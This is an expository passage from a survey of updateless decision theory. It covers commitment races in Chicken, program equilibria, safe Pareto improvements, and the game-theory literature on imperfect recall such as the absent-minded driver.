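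Hypotheses with opposed values cause a more technical failure. If we add one hypothesis that values only building a statue and another that values only not building it, no policy can benefit both. At least one of them gains nothing from any permitted policy, so the product of the gains is always zero, and the rule ranks the good bargain over puppies and rainbows no higher than the fallback. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy improves on the fallback for all of them. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning methods. He suggests requiring agreement only from a "winning coalition" of hypotheses that very probably includes the true human values, but he hasn't worked out how to choose one.

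### Is the agent still updateless?

One commenter on *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* said that an agent that changes its prior when it notices it is in the bad world isn't updateless and gives up the advantages of being so. That fairly describes Eventual Learning, which makes the agent updateless only about recent facts, but it doesn't describe open-minded updatelessness. When Omega first asks for money, the open-minded agent already knows that the coin could have landed either way. Its awareness therefore doesn't grow in later weeks, and it pays forever unless it changes its principles for setting priors. Revising the prior this way helps with possibilities the agent had missed but doesn't address Demski's original unease.

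Bargaining gives a less settled answer, because the result depends on what happens if the bargaining fails. In 2024 Demski imagined an agent with $500 that Omega visits five times. The agent's two possible selves, one for each side of the coin, bargain to maximise the product of their final wealth. Paying twice is best, since it leaves them with $20,500 and $300, a product of 6.15 million, against 6.1 million for paying three times and 0.25 million for never paying. But Demski assumed that both selves would get nothing if they failed to agree. In Geometric UDT, they would instead update and refuse to pay, so each would keep its $500. The self that pays can then only lose from a deal, so the agent never pays. It would pay if a second Omega offered the reverse deal on the same coin, because each self would then gain $9,900.

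This result also depends on treating the two sides as separate hypotheses. Under a single hypothesis that Omega tosses a fair coin, each payment has an expected value of $4,950, so the agent pays every time. Geometric UDT always maximises expected value under some fixed prior, so it remains updateless in form, but whether it accepts mixed-upside bargains depends on how someone divides the prior into hypotheses. Demski suggests weighting hypotheses by their probability to make the division matter less, but this wouldn't help here because the fallback still protects the side that pays.

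None of these rules needs a logical counterfactual when the problem specifies how others respond to each policy, as in the Chicken game. Macé and colleagues treat updatelessness as a way of planning separate from UDT, and their formula works with either EDT's conditional probabilities or FDT's interventions. They leave logical facts aside. If an open-minded agent became aware of a mathematical statement and saw its proof at the same moment, it would have to ask how probable the statement should have seemed before the proof. In the comments, they acknowledged that nobody knows how to assign such priors.

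## Evidence from models of bargaining: commitment races

When Alice played Chicken against a predictor, she chose a policy and the predictor responded to it. If her opponent also wants to choose a policy for her to respond to, both may commit to daring and crash. This kind of contest is called a commitment race, and it worries even researchers who accept the case for paying Omega.

### Why committing first wins

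*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two countries that both want an empty desert with oil under it. Each can send an army to claim the desert or keep its army at home. This is a game of Chicken, in which sending the army is daring and keeping it at home is swerving.

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | Alice −3, Bob −3 | Alice 2, Bob 0 |
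| Alice swerves | Alice 0, Bob 2 | Alice 1, Bob 1 |

Suppose first that nobody can commit. If Alice thinks Bob will dare with probability *d*, daring is worth 2 − 5*d* to her and swerving is worth 1 − *d*, so she should dare if *d* is below one quarter. In the only equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each dares a quarter of the time, and they crash in one game out of 16.

Now suppose Alice can throw her steering wheel out of the window while Bob watches. Bob then gets −3 if he drives straight and 0 if he swerves, so he swerves, and Alice gets 2. Bob could do the same to her, so each wants to do it first.

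The trouble starts when neither player can tell whether the other has already committed. Suppose Alice gives probability *m* to Bob being mild, meaning that he swerves whether or not she commits. Otherwise, he has already committed to dare. Committing is then worth 2*m* − 3(1 − *m*) = 5*m* − 3 to Alice. If she stays flexible, she shares with a mild Bob and gives way to a committed one, which is worth *m*. She should therefore commit if *m* is above 75%. If she expects an uncommitted Bob to use any delay to commit himself, staying flexible is worth nothing, and she should commit if *m* is above 60%.

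If Alice and Bob each think the other is 80% likely to be mild, each expects a payoff of 1 from committing and 0.8 from staying flexible. So both commit, and each gets −3. Their arithmetic is right, but their 80% estimate is wrong in a world full of agents who reason like this, because hardly any of them are mild. Alice could have worked that out by thinking about Bob a little longer, but in a commitment race she may not want to.

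### When thinking counts as moving second

Daniel Kokotajlo described the commitment races problem in 2019. Agents that choose entirely by expected consequences make threats when they expect to benefit and give in to credible threats, so whoever commits first can dictate terms to the rest. Kokotajlo counts Bob as committing before Alice if she knows about his commitment by the time she chooses. This depends on the order in which each agent learns and decides things, rather than on clock time.

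Agents therefore have a reason to bind themselves while they are still ignorant. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Many years later they meet and go to war, though each meant only to defend itself.

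Soto came to see this as a general trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. Alice could watch Bob and dare only if he doesn't. She would never crash, but if Bob knew her policy, he would dare, because his move determines hers.

Alice doesn't have to see Bob's move for this to happen:

1. Alice plans to think about Bob before deciding, and will swerve if she concludes that he has committed to daring.
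2. Bob can work this out, at least roughly.
3. Bob therefore gains by committing, because Alice will realise that he has.
4. Alice thinks it over, reaches the right conclusion and swerves.

Her thinking crudely simulates Bob, and a few general facts about the incentives in Chicken might produce the same result. If she sees this coming, she may prefer to commit now, based on vague opinions. The same difficulty arises with logical updatelessness, where an agent loses money by acting on its own calculations. Demski has described a UDT agent as wanting to move first in every game while also wanting to understand how everyone else will react.

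The argument requires Bob to predict Alice better than chance and commitments to be visible. One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver could wear a blindfold. If both drivers do, neither gains by throwing out a steering wheel, and they again crash in one game out of 16. Kokotajlo replied that putting on a blindfold is much like a commitment, since it binds the driver to act on prior beliefs.

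### Does updatelessness cause the race?

The Chicken calculation uses only ordinary causation. Throwing out the wheel causes Bob to swerve, so CDT agents that can bind themselves will race too. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, gives an example that applies to agents of any kind. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but neither can check what the other has done until after a delay. Both may lock in their demands before learning that they are incompatible.

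Derek Parfit also described this problem in 1984, before UDT existed. He imagined self-interested people who cannot hide their intentions. Each would gain by becoming someone who always carries out threats, and the others would then gain by becoming people who always ignore them. In his story, a man with a bomb enslaves his only companion on an island, and the slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. One day the former master forgets this and threatens to explode the bomb unless he is given a coconut. The companion refuses, so the man carries out his threat and both die.

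So updatelessness makes a commitment race easier to enter, though it doesn't cause the race. A CDT agent must have a way to bind itself and use it in time. Without one, it at least gives way when it sees that its opponent has already committed. An updateless agent behaves as though it had bound itself when it knew least, even if it has never heard of commitment races. Kokotajlo compared becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, and DiGiovanni counts the decision to follow UDT as itself a commitment.

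Updatelessness won't necessarily prevent commitment races. Some people hope it will, because an updateless agent never has to fear information, but it does nothing to make Alice's prior compatible with Bob's. If each thinks the other is 80% likely to be mild, they crash however much they learn afterwards. Open-minded updatelessness would help if Alice had never thought of hard-liners, but not if she had already given them a 20% probability.

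Updateless agents don't always crash, either. If Alice thinks, under her prior, that Bob is less than 60% likely to be mild, her best policy is to stay flexible. Two copies of one program that know they are copies will both swerve, since if one dared, both would, and each would get −3. The danger comes from agents with different priors that commit before checking whether their commitments are compatible.

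### Refusing to reward threats

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only to agents that behave foolishly when someone appears to have committed. Suppose he and another person have $10 to split, and he considers $5 each fair. The other person demands $6, and both get nothing if he refuses. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then get slightly less than $5 on average, so making the demand early or firmly doesn't help them.

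The same policy works in Chicken. If Bob commits to daring and Alice swerves with probability *s*, he gets 2*s* − 3(1 − *s*) = 5*s* − 3 on average. He could have had 1 by sharing, which is more if *s* is below 0.8, so Alice can deter him by daring back slightly more than a fifth of the time. If he commits anyway, she loses about 0.6 points on average compared with always swerving. An agent that updated on Bob's commitment would always swerve, because daring back could no longer deter him. Yudkowsky's remedy for the race therefore uses updatelessness, and it needs no theory of logical counterfactuals if Bob can see Alice's policy.

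The policy deters only opponents who respond to it. If Bob committed himself before learning anything about Alice, her policy came too late to influence him, and he did so for the same reason she might, to avoid losing bargaining power. The two sides also need similar ideas of fairness. If they honestly disagree, with Bob believing he deserves $6 and Alice believing he deserves $5, the deal collapses one time in six even though neither is a bully. Bob could even adopt a policy of punishing people whose idea of fairness differs from his, to pressure Alice into changing hers.

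Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such escalation. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, and doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky replied that he had been describing properties a solution would need, and agreed that he couldn't resolve the underlying problem.

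### Agents that can read each other's code

A player's commitment can depend on the other player's commitment. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's prisoner's dilemma, the players each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. A player who commits to cooperating unconditionally gets only 1, because the other player then does best by defecting. Now suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code, and both submit "if your code is the same as mine, cooperate, and otherwise defect". Both players get 3. A player who switched to any other program would face a defector and get at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch. This pair of programs is a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz developed in 2004.

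Requiring code to match exactly is fragile, since one extra space would prevent cooperation. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes a more robust version that lets two differently written programs cooperate. It uses Löb's theorem, the same theorem that led an agent to settle for $5. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, and the programs can prove this about themselves. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so both cooperate.

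Program games also avoid the problem of logical counterfactuals, because Alice can find out what would happen if she submitted a different program by running that program against Bob's. But Bob has to show her his code. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that revealing source code, or even a plan for responding to other people's commitments, may be impractical.

Private information causes further trouble, because a country may not want to reveal how strong its army is. In 2023 DiGiovanni and Clifton studied programs that disclose such facts only on certain conditions, such as the other side disclosing its own. They proved that under suitable assumptions such programs can sustain efficient outcomes, where nobody can do better without making someone else worse off. But many divisions of the gains can be efficient, and the result doesn't determine which one the agents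 should choose.

That remaining choice is enough to cause the crash again. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) illustrates this with two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each person expects the other to submit a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot unless it meets a program that never yields. The best reply is a program that never yields, so both people submit one and the meeting doesn't happen, even though each program could read the other perfectly and neither person moved first.

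DiGiovanni explains why it may not be enough for each side to promise to back down if their demands turn out to be incompatible. If Bob can see that Alice will back down, he has a reason to demand more, so she may prefer a commitment she can't revoke.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Another approach still lets the parties make incompatible demands but makes the resulting conflict less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how they play that leaves everyone at least as well off as before, however they would otherwise have played.

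In the full version of Oesterheld and Conitzer's desert example, each country can also send its leader without an army. An unarmed country would lose badly to an armed one, so by default both raise armies. The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions and have no idea what the commissions will choose. The parliaments can jointly tell the commissions to send only leaders, and reward them as though a clash between two leaders were as bad as a war. The commissions then face the same choice, with the same rewards, as before. If they would have gone to war, two leaders turn up in the desert instead, and each country gets 1 rather than −3. If one side would have yielded, it still yields.

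Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each commission must also be bound by its instructions, and each parliament's instructions must apply only if the other parliament gives matching instructions. The parliaments don't need a theory of who would win the bargaining.

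Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, showed that the players can sometimes do this themselves, with promises that an outsider can check afterwards. In their example, two countries disputing a newly ice-free seaway agree to play a "token game" on paper first, then do what the agreed rules prescribe for its result. An outcome that would have been worth *v* to a country becomes worth 0.6*v* + 2, so a payoff of 0 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3.2, and the best payoff in dispute, 5, stays at 5. The token game has the same structure as the original, so the countries should play it the same way, and neither can lose by agreeing to it. But improvements are often hard to find. For promises that only rule out certain actions, deciding whether any improvement exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

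*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a third party that chooses which game a group will play. The third party also has to compare games without knowing which of several equilibria the players would reach.

These results show that everyone would be better off with the improvement, but an agent may still refuse it out of fear that the other side will bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this problem for agents that have beliefs about each other and maximise expected utility. Their programs first compute the outcome of both sides' original plans. If it is inefficient, each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept instead, and this set can depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the original plans stand.

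DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well if it uses a program of this kind that protects a certain minimum, which is the lowest payoff the agent gets in any efficient outcome. For the meeting, the minimum is 1 each, so the two people always meet. For Alice and Bob in Chicken, it is 0 each, which is what a driver gets by giving way completely. This is far better than −3 but worse than sharing. A fallback that gives the other side no more than it would get by giving way completely shouldn't tempt it to be more aggressive. They also show that no higher minimum is possible in general.

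The theorem assumes that the agents know all the payoffs, can read each other's code exactly and choose their programs independently. They must also use the same rule for picking from the overlap, and each must be certain that the other won't punish it for offering a fallback. In a 2026 research agenda, DiGiovanni treats several of these assumptions as open questions and reports a flaw in the 2024 program. The program offers the fallback unconditionally, so an opponent has little to lose by negotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but DiGiovanni hasn't confirmed it formally.

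He also lists what he calls verifiable logical counterfactuals among the assumptions. Alice needs to know how Bob's commitment would have responded if she had made a different one. If his commitment is a short program, she can run it on another input, but if Bob is an agent that reasons about Alice before responding, his response may be much harder to verify.

Making conflict less harmful can also create a moral hazard. An AI might demand 60% because it expects any war to be harmless, but only 50% if it knew the other side would refuse the arrangement. The higher demand makes a real war more likely if the other side does refuse. Finally, there are usually many safe Pareto improvements, and parties that insist on different ones have a new bargaining problem. The 2024 theorem limits the damage from this disagreement, but the parties can still fight over everything above the minimum.

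### A delay before commitments bind

*Boomerang*, a protocol posted on LessWrong, would give agents time to notice that their commitments clash. Every commitment is public and timestamped, but becomes binding only after a fixed delay, say one minute. Before then, the agent who made it must submit a coded final decision to keep or withdraw it, which nobody can read until the deadline has passed. A final decision may depend on another agent's only if that agent's deadline is earlier.

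Suppose Alice commits to daring one second into the game and Bob, who hasn't seen this, does the same a second later. Under the protocol, Bob can submit "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". Alice can't make her decision depend on Bob's, because her deadline comes first. She keeps her commitment, and Bob swerves. An additional rule lets them negotiate something better, such as Bob paying Alice a little for both of them to stop.

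Agents still race to be first, but a tie no longer has to end in a crash. Bob could stubbornly dare anyway, perhaps to build a reputation for ruthlessness. A larger difficulty is that everyone must use the same commitment system, and committing outside it must have a serious downside. A commenter doubted that this would work for real commitment races, because most involve improvised commitments that no central system controls. Alice would also prefer a commitment that takes effect immediately. A timestamp records when an agent published its commitment, so it can't settle a race between agents that bind themselves by declining to think.

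### Would hard-liners survive?

Even if no reply works in every case, competition or training might weed out agents that commit rashly, as Soto's comparison of updateless agents with reckless gamblers suggests. If a bet doubles the stake 60% of the time and otherwise loses it, a gambler who stakes everything each time maximises expected wealth, which grows by 20% a round, but has only a 0.6% chance of avoiding ruin for ten rounds. Under the Kelly rule, the gambler stakes a fifth of their wealth each time, which gives typical growth of about 2% a round and never leads to ruin. Soto suggests that agents who update are similarly cautious, because they can always avoid a crash by giving way.

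The comparison is imperfect, since the reckless gambler's mistake is staking too much, not failing to update. An updateless agent that cared about the logarithm of its wealth would follow the Kelly rule too. Soto also sees a force in the other direction, because agents who always give way may lose most of their resources to those who don't.

The Chicken table shows how these two forces could balance. Suppose a fraction *h* of a large population always dares, and everyone else gives way to these hard-liners and shares with each other. Hard-liners earn 2 − 5*h* on average and the others 1 − *h*. If successful types spread, hard-liners increase until they make up a quarter of the population. Everyone then earns 0.75 on average, less than the 1 they would earn without hard-liners. If each side lost 100 points in a crash instead of 3, hard-liners would level off at about 1%. So selection makes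 hard-liners rarer as crashes get worse, but doesn't eliminate them.

This reasoning also depends on many encounters between many agents, so we can infer little from it about two powerful AIs that meet once. Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and coordinate without entering commitment races. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident.

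## How much of updatelessness game theory already had

Committing to a policy for Chicken means choosing a strategy before play begins, and game theorists had been comparing strategies that way for decades before UDT. Some of UDT's developers have acknowledged the overlap. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, by the LessWrong contributor cousin_it (2014), treated UDT's problems as games for one player. Five weeks later, cousin_it divided the theory into two parts in a comment on the forum. "Simple UDT" covers cases where the agent has the full set of possible histories and knows every place where it appears in them. cousin_it called this part "basically a reformulation of a certain kind of single-player games" that game theorists already knew well. In "general UDT", the agent has to find those places itself, and many of the problems are unsolved.

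The claim about simple UDT is mostly right. The older literature even contains a few arguments that updateless theorists later came up with again.

### Strategies on a tree

Game theorists draw a game as a tree. Play starts at a single node, and each branch leading from a node is an action. At some nodes a player chooses the action, at others chance determines it with fixed probabilities, and every path ends in a payoff. Nodes that a player can't tell apart form an information set. A strategy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every information set, so it is the same thing as a policy. Its value is its average payoff calculated from the start of the tree, and UDT 1.1 maximises this value.

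A player has perfect recall if it remembers which information sets it has visited and what it did at each. Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and most game theorists then left imperfect recall alone. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) restates a well-known result: for a single player with perfect recall, a strategy is best at the start if and only if the player would never gain by changing it later. Such a player therefore makes the same choices whether it plans ahead or updates along the way, as with Dai's urn.

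Game theorists had also thought of one player as several. In the agent form, which they usually trace to Kuhn, each information set gets its own player and all these players share one payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein credit the economist Robert Strotz with a similar framework in 1956. In 1957 the mathematician John Isbell described an organisation whose members have the same interests but act at different moments, each following instructions from the centre. The complete set of instructions is a strategy. An updateless agent treats its possible selves much as this organisation treats its members.

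### The absent-minded driver

A player who forgets may plan one action in advance and prefer another after updating. In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, a man in a bar is planning his drive home. The second exit from the highway takes him home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The two junctions look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other, so both are in one information set.

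If he can't randomise, he has to do the same thing at both junctions. Exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1, so he plans to continue. When he reaches a junction, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach a junction. His reasoning then becomes circular. If he would exit here, he would also have exited at the first junction, so this must be the first junction, and he should continue.

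Randomising improves the plan but doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability *p* at each junction, the plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it is 4/3. A driver with this plan reaches the second junction two thirds as often as the first, so at a junction he gives probability α = 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he now reconsiders and picks a new *p* for this junction and any later one. Its value is

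$$\alpha(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p).$$

With α = 3/5, the best choice is to continue with probability *p* = 1/3, which seems to be worth 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping to the plan. But a driver who always continued with probability 1/3 would average only 1 per trip. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19 per trip.

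### Planning and acting

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but that there is no paradox. Planning optimality is about the best single rule for both junctions, chosen in the bar. Action optimality is about what to do at the junction he has reached. There he controls only his present action, and he takes his behaviour at the other junction as given. If he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction, his options are:

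- exiting now, worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continuing now, worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

They are equal, so he has no reason to depart from 2/3. Piccione and Rubinstein had proved in their own paper that the best plan always passes this test.

In their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein accepted this as a plausible model of the driver but not the only one. They asked why he should believe that changing his action now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances. Defenders of EDT raise much the same objection to CDT.

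They also imagined that a program computes the driver's strategy at each junction, and that he can then replace it with one that continues with a different fixed probability. A driver who updates on having reached a junction will sometimes want to replace a program that follows the best plan. This problem is very close to the question behind tiling, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff took up sixteen years later. An updateless driver keeps the program because he judges any replacement as he would have at the bar, where no plan is worth more than 4/3.

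In *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, Itzhak Gilboa argued that a well-formed decision problem never puts two junctions on the same route into one information set. He replaced the driver with two agents who are equally likely to act first and who take each other's choices as given. In their only symmetric equilibrium, both continue with probability 2/3. In another equilibrium, one always exits and the other always continues, for an average payoff of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that a single absent-minded driver could never achieve this.

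Dai took up the dispute in a 2009 LessWrong post, also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. He wrote that in problems like this one UDT is "essentially equivalent to planning-optimality", and he wondered why Aumann and his colleagues hadn't simply told the driver to work out the best plan again at each junction and follow it. Piccione and Rubinstein had published UDT's recommendation for this kind of problem twelve years before UDT. They called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior", although they had no settled view on how to resolve the paradox.

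Dai was not entirely happy with UDT's answer, because UDT never calculates the probability of being at the first junction. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry, has an example where such a probability seems useful. Suppose the car continues with probability ½ at each junction, and a $30 lottery ticket pays $100 if the car ends up at the motel. A passenger who buys one ticket at the start loses $5 on average. A passenger who can't tell the junctions apart and buys a ticket at each one gains $5 on average, because a ticket is a good bet at the second junction. At a junction, the passenger thinks there is a one-third chance of ending up at the motel, so buying looks right. But ranking policies from the start also favors buying, and it doesn't require the probability of being at the first junction.

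### Time inconsistency in economics

Economists have also studied plans that people later want to abandon. Strotz studied people whose tastes change over time, so that they don't stick to their earlier plans. In 1977 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy afresh at each date than by following a fixed rule. In one of their examples, the best policy is to build no flood defences on a plain, so that nobody builds houses there. But if people expect the government to protect any houses built there, they build them, and the government then pays for the defences.

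The public in this example responds to the government's policy much as the driver in Parfit's desert responds to the hitchhiker's. The government gains from its own restraint, so this is all-upside updatelessness. The usual remedy is a law or an independent institution that binds the government, whereas an updateless agent (like the philosophers' resolute chooser) needs only its own reasoning. Piccione and Rubinstein stressed that their absent-minded driver is a different case, since neither his tastes nor his information about chance events has changed.

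### Stable plans that are not the best

More recent work on imperfect recall separates the driver's problem into what a player controls and how likely it is to be at each node. A CDT player assumes that changing one choice leaves its others the same, while an EDT player assumes that it would make the same choice at every node in the information set.

The rival beliefs take their names from Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which someone wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. On waking, thirders give heads a probability of 1/3 because they count wakings, while halvers keep it at 1/2. Schwarz (2008) argued in *The Absentminded Driver* that the driver's paradox depends on thirder beliefs and disappears for halvers.

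Each set of beliefs suits a different decision theory. In an example from Piccione and Rubinstein, a coin toss sends a player past either one node or two. At each node, someone offers the player a bet that wins $1.10 on the one-node route and loses $1 on the two-node route. A halver who treats each bet separately accepts, expecting to gain five cents. But on the two-node route the player accepts twice and loses $2, so the average result is a loss of 45 cents. An EDT player with halver beliefs refuses, because accepting at one node on the two-node route means accepting at both.

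Combining EDT with thirder beliefs causes the opposite mistake. A reader of Dai's post worked out that the driver would then continue with probability 0.53, because he would count trips past both junctions twice even though each trip has only one payoff.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) relates the resulting equilibria to the best plan, crediting the result to earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer. The best plan, or ex ante optimal strategy, is always an equilibrium for an EDT player with halver beliefs, meaning that the player never wants to change its choice at any single information set. Every such equilibrium is also an equilibrium for a CDT player with thirder beliefs. The converse of each statement is false.

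Their example has two information sets. The player chooses L, C or R at the first, which it may visit twice, and X or Y at the second. It earns 5 for choosing both L and R at the first set and then X, 1 for choosing R and then Y, and 0 otherwise.

| Strategy | Average payoff | Equilibrium for CDT? | Equilibrium for EDT? | Best plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, then X | 0 | Yes | No | No |
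| Always R, then Y | 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| L or R with equal chances, then X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A CDT player who always chooses C can't get the payoff of 5 by changing one choice, because that takes both an L and an R. An EDT player avoids this problem because it can consider randomising on both visits. But an EDT player who always chooses R and then Y is stuck too, because it would have to change its behaviour at both information sets at once.

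A strategy's value is a polynomial in its probabilities, such as 4*p* − 3*p*² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues prove that the CDT equilibria are exactly the strategies that satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum, which means that, to a first approximation, no small change in the probabilities raises the value.

The driver's case shows why. At the first junction, continuing is worth 4 − 3*p* and exiting is worth 0; at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. He visits the first junction once per trip and the second *p* times on average. Weighted by these visits, the advantage of continuing is (4 − 3*p*) + *p*(1 − 4) = 4 − 6*p*, which is the slope of his expected payoff, 4*p* − 3*p*². The slope is zero only at *p* = 2/3, which is the best plan. In other games, a first-order point can be a local maximum that isn't the best plan, or not a maximum at all.

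The distinction between a stable plan and the best plan also applies to Dai's step from UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1. In the two-button game, pressing red twice is an equilibrium but not the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein gave the same kind of example in 1997. In theirs, a player forgets its first move, and treating each information set as a separate self doesn't rule out the worse of two matching strategies. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček, 2016) gives a case where the player forgets a chance event instead. Choosing the best action at each information set can leave the player with a payoff of 2, when the best plan is worth almost 2.5.

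In a Nash equilibrium, no player would gain by changing strategy alone. A game with several players may have no such equilibrium if a player forgets her earlier choices. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a penalty taker who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again before kicking. She can score only if her two choices match. If she always picks the same side, the goalkeeper learns to cover it. If she picks at random each time, her choices differ half the time, and she would do better to settle on one side. The game has no Nash equilibrium unless she can make one random choice and remember it.

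UDT has similar trouble with more than one player. It works when all the players want the same thing. *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, a 2018 forum post, points out that in that case everyone following UDT is an equilibrium with the highest possible expected payoff. When the players' goals differ, choosing the best plan doesn't settle whose plan should win, as the commitment races showed.

### Can CDT justify the best plan?

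So far, the player's other selves have been exact copies. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask whether the approach also works for predictors and for people who merely reason alike. "Anthropics" here means an agent's beliefs about where it is or which copy it is.

Cooper and colleagues start with the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the real agent or a simulation that the predictor runs to decide whether to fill the closed box. Leaving the $1,000 causes the real agent to get $1,000,000 more if the choice is simulated, and costs $1,000 if the choice is real. A CDT agent therefore expects to gain ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 by leaving it. Cooper and colleagues trace this idea to several writers, including Scott Aaronson in 2005 and Radford Neal in 2006,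 both before UDT.

For looser links, they use a dependence function, which gives another party's probability of each action for every policy the agent might have. In their example, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice with no memory in between and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. If both sisters cooperate, Dorothea gets 3, and if neither does, she gets 2. She gets 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora does so on each occasion with probability

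$$F(p) = \tfrac{1}{6} + 2p^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}p^3.$$

This is exactly what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite otherwise. Dorothea can therefore believe that she is the real Dorothea with probability 1/7 and one of the six simulations with probability 6/7. Given those beliefs, CDT allows her to always defect, to cooperate with probability about 0.36, or to cooperate with probability about 0.88. The last is the best plan, worth about 2.19. The second is the worst of all her possible policies, worth about 1.68. Suitable beliefs can therefore make the best plan acceptable to a CDT agent without leading the agent to choose it.

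Cooper and colleagues prove that such beliefs exist whenever the dependence function is differentiable, meaning it has no jumps or sharp corners, and other parties randomise independently each time they act. The agent gives more weight to being a party that responds strongly to small changes in the agent's policy. The best plan is then always among the policies CDT allows.

The approach can fail when the dependence function has jumps. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem where CDT rejects the best plan under any reasonable beliefs about location. Reasonable beliefs must take seriously the possibility of being an exact copy and give no probability to situations that can't arise. Their positive result also doesn't cover a predictor that fills the box only if the agent is at least 95% likely to leave the $1,000, because the prediction jumps at 95%.

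Calling a plan "best" also assumes a decision theory. Cooper and colleagues calculate a policy's value by conditioning on it, as EDT does. CDT's plan would differ whenever the prediction came before the planning.

### What the tree leaves out

Drawing counterfactual mugging as a game tree shows what these methods assume. Suppose that on tails, Omega finds out what the agent would have done by simulating it seeing heads. The real agent on heads and the simulated agent on tails are then at two nodes in one information set. Paying is worth $450, as in the original story, and the agent has perfect recall. As in Demski's calibrated version of transparent Newcomb, it can update on everything it sees and still pay, because it may be in the simulation.

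That removes what made Nesov's puzzle hard. If the agent is certain that the coin landed heads, the two nodes no longer belong in one information set. A standard tree then can't make the payoff on tails depend on what the agent would have done on heads, because payoffs depend only on the path taken. The modeler has to add the prediction as a second move by the same player.

Transparent Newcomb becomes a version of the driver's problem. The predictor first shows a simulated agent two full boxes. If the simulated agent takes both, the real agent finds the large box empty and gets $1,000. If it leaves the small box, the real agent also sees two full boxes and can take both for $1,001,000 or only the large one for $1,000,000. Leaving the small box corresponds to continuing past a junction, and with these payoffs the best plan is to leave it every time. *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* likewise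 treats the driver's problem as a Newcomb-like case, in which the correlation comes from memory loss rather than a predictor.

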